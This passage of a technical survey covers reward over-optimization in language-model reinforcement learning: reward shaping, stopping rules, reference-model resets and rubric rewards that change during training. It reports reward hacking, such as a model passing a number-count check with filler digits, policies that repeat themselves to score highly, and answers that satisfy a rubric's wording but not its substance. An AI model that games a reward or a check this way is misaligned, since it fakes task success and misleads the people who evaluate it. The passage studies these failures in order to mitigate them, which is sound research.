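Results varied when Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and the unshaped score on other models, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. With PPO, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model's win rate eventually fell to zero without shaping but remained stable with PAR. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate also collapsed without shaping but stayed above 60% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily under both. DPO, which needs no shaping, was also a strong method on this dataset.

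### A smaller effect under GRPO

PAR made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the unshaped score fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. The two measures also diverged with PAR, but the win rate ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with the unshaped score (84%) than with PAR (81%).

Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic. If PAR helps mainly by keeping the critic stable, it should help less when an algorithm has no critic.

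The formulas suggest a second reason, which the study did not test. GRPO standardizes the PAR rewards again within each group, so the late rewards of 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 become −1.65, 0.30, 0.30 and 1.05. The best answer gets somewhat less than the 1.41 it would have received from raw scores, but this second standardization removes most of the shrinkage.

PPO also rescales its advantages, but in this implementation they already include the KL penalty, so a small PAR reward stays small relative to the penalty. GRPO adds the penalty after standardizing the rewards, so standardizing scales up a small reward but not the penalty. Running GRPO with PAR but without dividing by the standard deviation would show how much this matters.

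### Knowing when to stop

The average PAR reward can't exceed 1, so it levels off as the policy scores further above the reference. Fu and colleagues found that the win rate was still high when this plateau began, and they propose stopping training at that point. This requires no extra measurement, since the program already records the reward.

A reward standardized within a group always averages zero, so it has no such plateau. With a running mean and deviation, the average stays slightly above zero while scores are climbing and returns to zero when they stop. The return to zero marks the end of growth in the proxy score, which may come long after true quality has peaked. Raw scores don't help either, because in the failed runs they kept rising as the answers got worse.

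A plateau is a useful signal only if it begins in the right place, which depends on the shape of the function. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid centered three points above the reference. It levels off too, but reward hacking occurred late in training. They leave open how quickly a shaped reward should rise and flatten.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule with a guarantee. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. A policy's average reward is a sum of these frequencies with the rewards as weights, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The angle between two directions measures how much the two reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

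Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. If ‖R‖ is the most proxy reward that a step of length 1 could gain, this step gains ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case the true reward's direction lies another θ away, so the step can reduce true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90°. This happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, which gives the rule: stop before the first step for which

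gain in proxy reward / distance moved < ‖R‖ sin θ

If θ is 30°, for example, training stops when each unit of movement gains less than half the maximum.

Up to that point, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily, as it does when training always takes the steepest available path, the stopping point gives the best worst-case result along that path. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still stops before the true reward can fall. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may do as badly as if training had continued.

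In small simulated environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward might decrease, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

The rule compares each policy with the one before it, but the threshold is fixed and in the proxy's own units. Standardized rewards can't be used to check whether a gain meets the threshold because they discard the gain's size. Stopping at PAR's plateau is similar, since both methods end training when further change adds little reward. PAR users, however, look at the gain per training step and have no estimate of θ. Applying the full rule to a language model would also require estimating an occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment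 and gives noisy results.

### Ranking answers against a frozen model

PAR asks how likely an answer is to beat a reference answer. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, instead use the answer's rank. Its reward is the share of the frozen reference model's answers that score no higher:

q(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), with y′ drawn from the reference model

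An answer that beats 90% of the reference answers gets a reward of 0.9, whatever the scale of the reward model's scores. Once an answer beats all of them, a higher score doesn't increase its reward.

The method, QRPO, uses this to calculate how likely each answer should become. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(q/β)/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For an ordinary reward, Z is very hard to estimate. But the ranks of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

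Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

QRPO gives each answer a fixed target for how likely it should be relative to the reference model, and the updates stop once the policy reaches it. With β = 0.1, the top-ranked answer should become about 10 times as likely as under the reference model, and an answer of middle rank about 0.07 times as likely. At β = 0.003, which often gave the best benchmark results, the ratio for the top answer is about 333, so the policy can drift much further from the reference model.

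The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against an opponent stronger than the starting model, after training on two different datasets. The last column is the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems. REBEL learns from the difference between two answers' scores, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that adjusts for length.

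| Method | Magpie-Air | UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 32.7% |

On a Mistral model, QRPO did about as well as the best alternative. The chat results used only one reference answer per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one reference, the estimated rank is 1 if the answer scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. This is PAR with a step function instead of a sigmoid.

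QRPO also showed little sign of bias toward longer answers, unlike DPO and SimPO. REBEL shared this advantage, so it probably comes from learning from the reward model's actual scores, not from the rank transformation. Matrenok and colleagues chose the best model for each method on separate validation data, so their results do not show whether ranks delay over-optimization in a long training run.

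### A bonus with an upper limit

A frozen model can also help when a program checks the answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with an added constraint that a program can verify. When one answer had to contain exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the check with little more than the digits 0 to 4. Judges gave this reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

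Their method, CALIF, adds a bonus for answers that look like plausible replies to the request itself. Before training, the frozen starting model writes one answer with the constraint and one without it. The program then computes the average log-probability per token that this model gives each answer when it sees only the request. The two values set a lower and an upper limit:

- Below the lower limit, the policy receives only the checker's reward.
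- Between the limits, it receives an extra 0.1 if the answer satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the upper limit, it receives nothing.

Across five model configurations, training with the checker alone raised the average score for satisfying constraints from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the constraint score less, to 34.64, but quality rose slightly, to 4.59. On three other benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the checker alone did so in 14.

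Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show why both limits are necessary. The "direct bonus" rewards a higher probability under the frozen model without any limits.

| Training reward | Constraints | Quality | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
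| Direct bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Under the direct bonus, the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and so get high probability. The frozen model's probability is also a proxy, and the policy exploited it as it had the checker. CALIF's upper limit is also stricter than PAR's, since an answer far above the reference keeps nearly the full reward under PAR but loses all of it under CALIF.

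When Yoon and colleagues increased the KL penalty enough to preserve the original quality, the constraint score rose only to 23.00, compared with 28.78 for CALIF. The penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including those needed to satisfy the constraint.

CALIF improved the constraint score and preserved quality with every bonus from 0.001 to 1, so the size of the bonus hardly seemed to matter. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens PAR's limit, may explain this by strengthening CALIF's bonus. If every answer in a group passes the check and only some earn the bonus, standardization gives the same advantages whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1.

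## Moving the reference model during training

Some developers replace the reference model during training with a recent copy of the policy, a step they call a reference reset. The reward stays the same, but the KL penalty drops to zero at each reset, so the policy can move further.

### How each reset loosens the limit

Let q be the original model, r the reward and b the strength of the penalty. As with QRPO, the best policy under the penalty is

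π₁(y|x) = q(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. After a reset, π₁ takes the place of q, so the best policy in the second round is π₁ multiplied by e^(r/b) and rescaled. Every further round multiplies by the same factor. After i rounds,

πᵢ(y|x) = q(y|x) e^(i·r(x, y)/b) / Zᵢ = q(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/(b/i)) / Zᵢ

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, i rounds with a penalty of strength b produce the same policy as a single round with the original reference and a penalty of b/i. For example, ten rounds at a strength of 0.3 are equivalent to one round at 0.03. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this result.

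In the "wedding" and "party" example, the rewards were 1 and 0.5 and the original model gave each word a 50% chance. With b = 1, each round adds 0.5 to the difference between the two logits:

| Rounds | P(wedding) | Divergence from latest reference | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.026 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.010 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.001 | 0.653 |

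By the tenth round the penalty is almost zero, even though the policy's divergence from the original is close to its maximum of 0.69. Resets therefore limit how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. With enough rounds, it gives only the answers with the highest proxy reward, as it would with no penalty.

The derivation assumes that every round runs until the policy reaches its optimum, and shorter rounds move the policy less. With a fixed reference, the policy settles where further reward no longer outweighs the penalty, but resets remove this natural stopping point, so the developer has to decide how many rounds to run.

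### Why developers began resetting

In 2024, Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced TR-DPO (trust region DPO), which replaces DPO's reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the motivation was a problem specific to DPO, which often makes preferred answers less likely along with the rejected ones.

An earlier method, Elastic Resets (2023), moves the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, periodically resets the policy to that average, and then resets the average to the original model. This pulls the policy back toward its starting point, whereas resetting the reference lets the policy move further away.

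ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning problems, resets the reference for a different reason. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward and progress stops. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) give the same reason in *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 136,000 problems whose answers a program could check. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems fell sharply. After they reset the reference and continued with the same settings, validation scores rose again.

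This result doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference, because every reset also cleared the optimizer's state (the stored averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update). In later runs the team also changed the training data, the number of answers per prompt and the length limit. The penalty was also very weak. At their β of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 produces a penalty of only 0.01. The penalty could dominate only if the divergence, or the noisy estimate of it used in training, became extremely large, though the report does describe sudden spikes in divergence.

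*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, describes a run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps and set β to 0.001. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the policy produced about 205,000 answers between replacements.

### A test with a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets also help when the reward is a learned model that the policy can exploit. They trained the policy to summarize Reddit posts. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a gold reward model replaced human judges. It had 8 billion parameters and labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy reward models.

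They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. They tuned the penalty separately for each method. For the smallest Pythia model, they tried strengths from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, so the penalty within a single round was several times stronger with resets.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary in the dataset:

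| Model | Before training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter one with a fixed reference. TR-DPO, however, stayed within two points of DPO.

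### Would a weaker penalty do the same?

Resets seem to do something that adjusting the KL penalty does not. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalty strengths with the original reference on Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets. The runs with resets had higher gold scores even at the same distance from the original model, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that a KL penalty leaves the gold score at a given distance unchanged.

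A more direct comparison was between a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06 and a run with resets and β = 0.3. According to the derivation, five rounds at 0.3 should lead to the same policy as one long round at 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

The researchers also kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This worked better than a constant penalty but not as well as resets.

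These results are consistent with the derivation. If both runs had reached the optimum it describes, they would have produced the same policy and earned the same gold reward. At least one must have stopped elsewhere, so the training path mattered. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that after a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. A weakening penalty toward the original model doesn't do this.

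### Flat regions and accurate rewards

As a broader explanation, they argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors in the reward model. A policy is at a sharp peak if a slight change in its parameters causes a large drop in proxy reward, and in a flat region if the reward hardly changes.

Two nearly identical answers should have similar true quality. If a reward model scores them very differently, it must be wrong about the difference. Suppose a fraction P of the pairs drawn from the policy are of this kind, with proxy scores more than K apart and true rewards at most m apart, where m is smaller than K. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss measures how poorly it predicts preferences between the policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues prove that this loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

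2 (σ(K) − σ(m))² P

where σ is the sigmoid function. With K = 2 and m = 0.5, the term in brackets is 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26. If a tenth of the pairs are of this kind, the extra loss is at least 0.013. That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random, but it grows with the number of such pairs and the size of the gap.

Training with small random batches tends to move a neural network toward flat regions, mostly after the reward has stopped rising, and long rounds allow time for this. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew much larger after each reset while the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell. The next round could then start in a region where the reward model was more accurate.

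This explanation also fits the effect of the reset interval. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals gave higher gold scores at a given distance from the original model. The researchers chose an interval of 200 steps because 400 required too much computation.

The evidence doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement, because other changes during a round could have made the measurements rise and fall together. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text doesn't have, and it covers only sharp errors. A reward model can also be wrong across a broad, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that seeking flatness could then encourage reward hacking.

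### A different result on general instructions

The advantage of resets largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. Here GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers. "Gradient regularization" in the table directly penalizes large gradients to favor flat regions and uses no KL penalty.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
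|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the whole procedure three times, training a new reward model each time. The fixed reference did better twice (25.1% against 22.3%, and 27.6% against 27.1%), and resets did better once (42.4% against 38.5%). The averages were practically equal, at 30.4% for the fixed reference and 30.6% for resets.

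Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. If they work by steering the policy away from the reward model's errors, they should help most when the reward model is weak. The pattern doesn't favor that explanation, but three repetitions are too few to settle the question.

Gradient regularization beat both KL methods at every size, which suggests that flat regions are useful and that a policy can reach them without moving its reference. In single-seed tests on the summarization task with Pythia 1B, however, its best score was 58.4%, below both the fixed reference (62.2%) and resets (78.1%). Those tests may have used different training lengths, but if the gap is real, flatness can't be the only reason resets helped there.

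### Evidence for a fixed anchor

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book based on small training runs, describes a failure called reference drift. The reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but the divergence from the reference keeps growing and scores on a separate evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, Verma advises keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. However, the chapter's summary still lists replacing the reference about every 100 steps as a remedy, which isn't entirely consistent with that advice.

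The failure Verma describes occurs with a fixed reference and a weak penalty, so it isn't direct evidence that resets cause harm. But it does reveal a monitoring problem, because a reset returns the measured divergence to zero and the developer loses that warning sign unless the program also records divergence from the original model.

More direct evidence comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns random noise into an image step by step. One task rewarded the model according to how accurately a program could read the text in the image. Their reference model is a running average of the trained model's parameters, so it follows the trained model gradually instead of jumping to a new copy.

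When the reference moved quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images became plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well with the text reader but no longer showed the scene in the prompt.

Their full method, CRD, moves the reference more slowly and adds a penalty for distance from the fixed pretrained model. The table compares it with two related methods on the text task. The researchers applied ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, to other prompts. Guidance is a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image.

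| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 |

CRD gave up some text accuracy but kept the original ImageReward score. The methods differ in several ways, and AWM with guidance also avoided the loss in ImageReward, so the table doesn't show how much the fixed anchor contributed. A test within CRD provides better evidence. In that test, a stronger anchor usually gave better-looking images but slowed training.

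The earlier derivation shows why a moving reference can control the speed of training while a fixed one limits the total drift. Suppose training penalizes the policy for distance from its latest copy, with strength b, and for distance from the original model, with strength c. Once the policy stops changing, it equals its latest copy, so the first penalty is zero and the policy is at the optimum for a fixed reference with strength c. In the "wedding" example with c = 0.25, the probability of "wedding" approaches 88% and stays there, however many resets follow.

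### Resets when the reward changes too

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried moving the reference in four simulated control problems: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, highway traffic and watering tomatoes on a grid. Their starting references were weak policies, some trained on only a few demonstrations. Staying close to a weak policy limits how good the result can be, so resetting the reference seems likely to help here.

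Researchers compared two methods that penalize distance from the reference model. They ran each method with a fixed reference and with one replaced after every round by the policy from the previous round. Replacing the reference did not substantially improve the results.

Their setting differs from the others because the program also learned a new reward from preferences in each round. With an ordinary KL penalty and rewards r₁ to rᵢ, the derivation gives a policy proportional to

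q(y|x) e^((r₁ + r₂ + … + rᵢ)/b)

Mistakes in the early rewards therefore remain in the sum even after the program has corrected them, whereas with a fixed reference only the latest reward counts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured distance by how often a policy visits each situation, or takes each action there, so the formula applies only approximately. Still, these lingering mistakes are one possible reason why resets might not help when the reward keeps changing.

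### Which differences could explain the results

The time between resets is one likely factor. Ackermann and colleagues trained well past the point where the reward leveled off, while the fast-moving image reference followed the model too closely for the model to settle. Their AlpacaFarm runs also gave resets less opportunity to help. The runs for the smallest and largest models lasted at most 500 steps, enough for two resets at the usual interval, and they stopped runs early based on the win rate. Early stopping also protects a policy with a fixed reference from late over-optimization, which reduces the advantage that resets could show.

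The kind of error in the reward probably matters too. Plain text on a flat background remains readable after small changes, so it may be a broad, flat maximum of the text reward. An anchor to the pretrained model would move the model away from it, but longer rounds would not. Zhu and colleagues also standardized rewards within each group, so small differences between images could keep changing the model as strongly as large ones in every round.

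In *Scaling Up RL*, a program checked answers to math problems by comparing each final answer with a known solution. Drift from the original model is less dangerous there because it doesn't make the checker less accurate, whereas it can make a learned reward model less accurate. But the policy may still lose abilities that the checker doesn't test.

Adding a weak fixed anchor to the summarization runs with resets would test these explanations. If the gold score did not fall, the benefit would not depend on unlimited drift.

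## Grading criteria rewritten during training

A developer can change the reward itself as the policy improves, instead of resetting the reference model. This is easiest when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to score an answer. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice and research reports, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

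### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric. Criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge sets cₖ(y) to 1 if answer y fits the description and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

S(x, y) = Σ wₖ cₖ(y) / (sum of the positive weights)

If a rubric has two desired features worth 9 and 3 points and a fault worth −4, an answer with the first feature and the fault scores (9 − 4)/12 = 0.42.

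A fixed rubric gives an absolute reward. The same answer earns the same score early and late in training, apart from inconsistencies in the judge, and a score of 1 means the answer meets every criterion in the rubric.

A list of grading criteria is never complete. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the criteria award 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full score as one that stays on the subject.

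### Meeting the wording without the substance

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that grading with a rubric goes wrong. Either the judge gives credit that the rubric doesn't justify, or the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure the judge's errors, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models grade the same answers. They then looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit when a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only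 one.

Judges also give credit for required content that is missing from an answer. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted the content it required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

A better judge doesn't fix gaps in the rubric. After training with the better judge on medical questions, the three strong models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric. When they graded without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for correctness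 or the absence of faults. They suggest this imbalance caused the decline, though their evidence is only correlational.

### The DR Tulu loop

One remedy for gaps in a fixed list of grading criteria is to keep adding to it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Tulu* for an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations.

Before training, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes an initial set of criteria. These stay in force throughout. Each training step then goes as follows:

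1. The policy researches the question several times and writes a group of answers.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It writes new positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
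4. The program combines the scores with the formula above and updates the policy with a variant of GRPO.
5. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only those at the top.

A criterion scored 0 or 1 has the largest standard deviation when half the answers meet it, so the loop favors criteria that the current policy satisfies about half the time.

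The judge still scores each answer against stated criteria rather than the policy's average. But the reward is no longer strictly absolute, because the criteria depend on what the policy has recently written. They also depend on the other answers in the same group, so subtracting the group mean may change the objective, as with other group-dependent rewards.

### How much the evolving criteria added

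Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four long-report benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. To find out which kind of rubric works best, Shao and colleagues ran shorter, 500-step tests using only fixed rubrics. A "general" rubric is one broad grading prompt for all questions, and a "closed-book" rubric is a set of criteria that a model wrote without searching. SQAv2 tests summaries of scientific literature, including their citations.

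| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before these runs | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Nearly all the improvement came from SQAv2. These runs used only scientific questions for training, which may be why scores on the other benchmarks barely changed or got worse.

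In a longer, 2,500-step comparison, removing the evolving criteria and keeping the search-based ones lowered scores by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. So rewriting the criteria helped, but a good fixed rubric could provide most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The method also doesn't depend on a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and did the judging, the average reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models.

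Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better benchmark results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that when criteria change, a rising score may reflect the changed standard instead of a better policy. A developer therefore needs a separate, fixed test to decide when to stop training.

### Comparing the policy with an earlier version

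Rezaei and colleagues keep human-written criteria and add new ones during training. At each step, the policy and a control model each write eight answers to a prompt. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, is a win rate decided by a language model, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science test.

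| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Added criteria, original model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Added criteria, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Most of the large gain on AlpacaEval disappears after the correction for length, so the judge was probably rewarding longer answers. The remaining gains over fixed rubrics are small but consistent in direction. Results were similar whether the policy's answers were compared with those of a recent version of the policy or of the frozen original.

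### Training the author of the criteria

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a second model alongside the policy to write the rubrics. The rubric-writing model earns more reward when its criteria spread the policy's answers further apart. It also earns rewards for varied criteria, for similarity to a fixed human rubric, and for criteria that help the policy revise its answers to score higher on that human rubric.

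The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The first two columns are percentages of the available points. MT-Bench, again scored out of 10, tests whether medical training harms other abilities.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.75 | 45.67 | 7.50 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 |
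| OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues' method) | 8.04 | 38.66 | 6.40 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 |
| EvoRubrics without the human rubric | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard was smaller, from 38.33 to 42.27. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge in both training and evaluation, so the gains may partly come from exploiting that judge. The poor result for OnlineRubrics conflicts with the findings in the original OnlineRubrics paper, which suggests that how well these methods work depends on the setting.

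The last row is the most informative. Without the human rubric as an anchor, the policy still improved on the kind of task it was trained on but got worse on the other two tests. Ding and colleagues warn that an unanchored rubric author may drift toward narrow criteria.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (RACE; Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites criteria only when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers. When the scores in a group of answers are nearly equal, RACE checks whether the answers are also alike. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once high, nearly equal scores become common, RACE pauses policy training and trains the model that writes the rubric on the saved pairs.

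An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.1 to 71.1 for fixed rubrics and 71.3 for a method that alternates between policy and rubric training every 50 steps. The benchmarks cover math, code, reasoning and factual knowledge. They have known correct answers, so exploiting the training judge wouldn't raise these scores.

RACE rewards the rubric author for widening the score gap between two saved answers in the order the old rubric ranked them. The program saved those answers because the old rubric scored them almost equally. If their order came from chance or the tie-breaking rule, the new criteria will turn it into a clear preference. GRPO carries a similar risk when it divides by a small standard deviation.

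### Moving criteria or better criteria

A rubric rewritten during training changes over time, and its criteria may also be better than the original's. *AMARIS* (2026) separates these effects by taking the final rubrics from a full run and using them, frozen, from the start of a new run. With rubrics specific to each prompt, the evolving rubrics beat the original ones by 1.7 to 2.3 points on four benchmarks, but beat the frozen final ones by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from better criteria, and changing the rubrics during training helped mainly as a way to find them.

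### What a deleted criterion used to do

Deleting a criterion that every answer meets can leave a training update unchanged. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to citing sources and explaining risks. Both answers in a group cite sources, but only the first explains the risks, so they score 1 and 0.5. Without the criterion on sources, they would score 1 and 0. Standardizing the scores within the group gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases.

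A rubric may drop its criterion for citing sources because the policy's recent answers all meet it. If some answers later stop citing sources, the old rubric would penalize them at once, but the new one won't until somebody notices and restores the criterion. The standard has become partly relative, since it covers only the qualities on which the policy's recent answers differed. In DR Tulu, the program never deletes the initial criteria, which limits this risk.

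The same rule also deletes criteria that no answer meets. Without the deletion, the first answer to meet such a criterion would earn a large advantage for doing so. The model may still be able to meet these criteria. In tests on medical questions, *RuACT* (2026) found that a model met such criteria in 1% of its ordinary answers, but in 91% when the prompt stated the criterion.

*RuACT* also offers an alternative to deleting a criterion that all answers meet. Splitting the criterion into finer ones raises the standard while keeping the old requirement. Answers that all met a criterion often still differed in quality, and splitting it raised the average contrast between their scores from 0.053 to 0.365.

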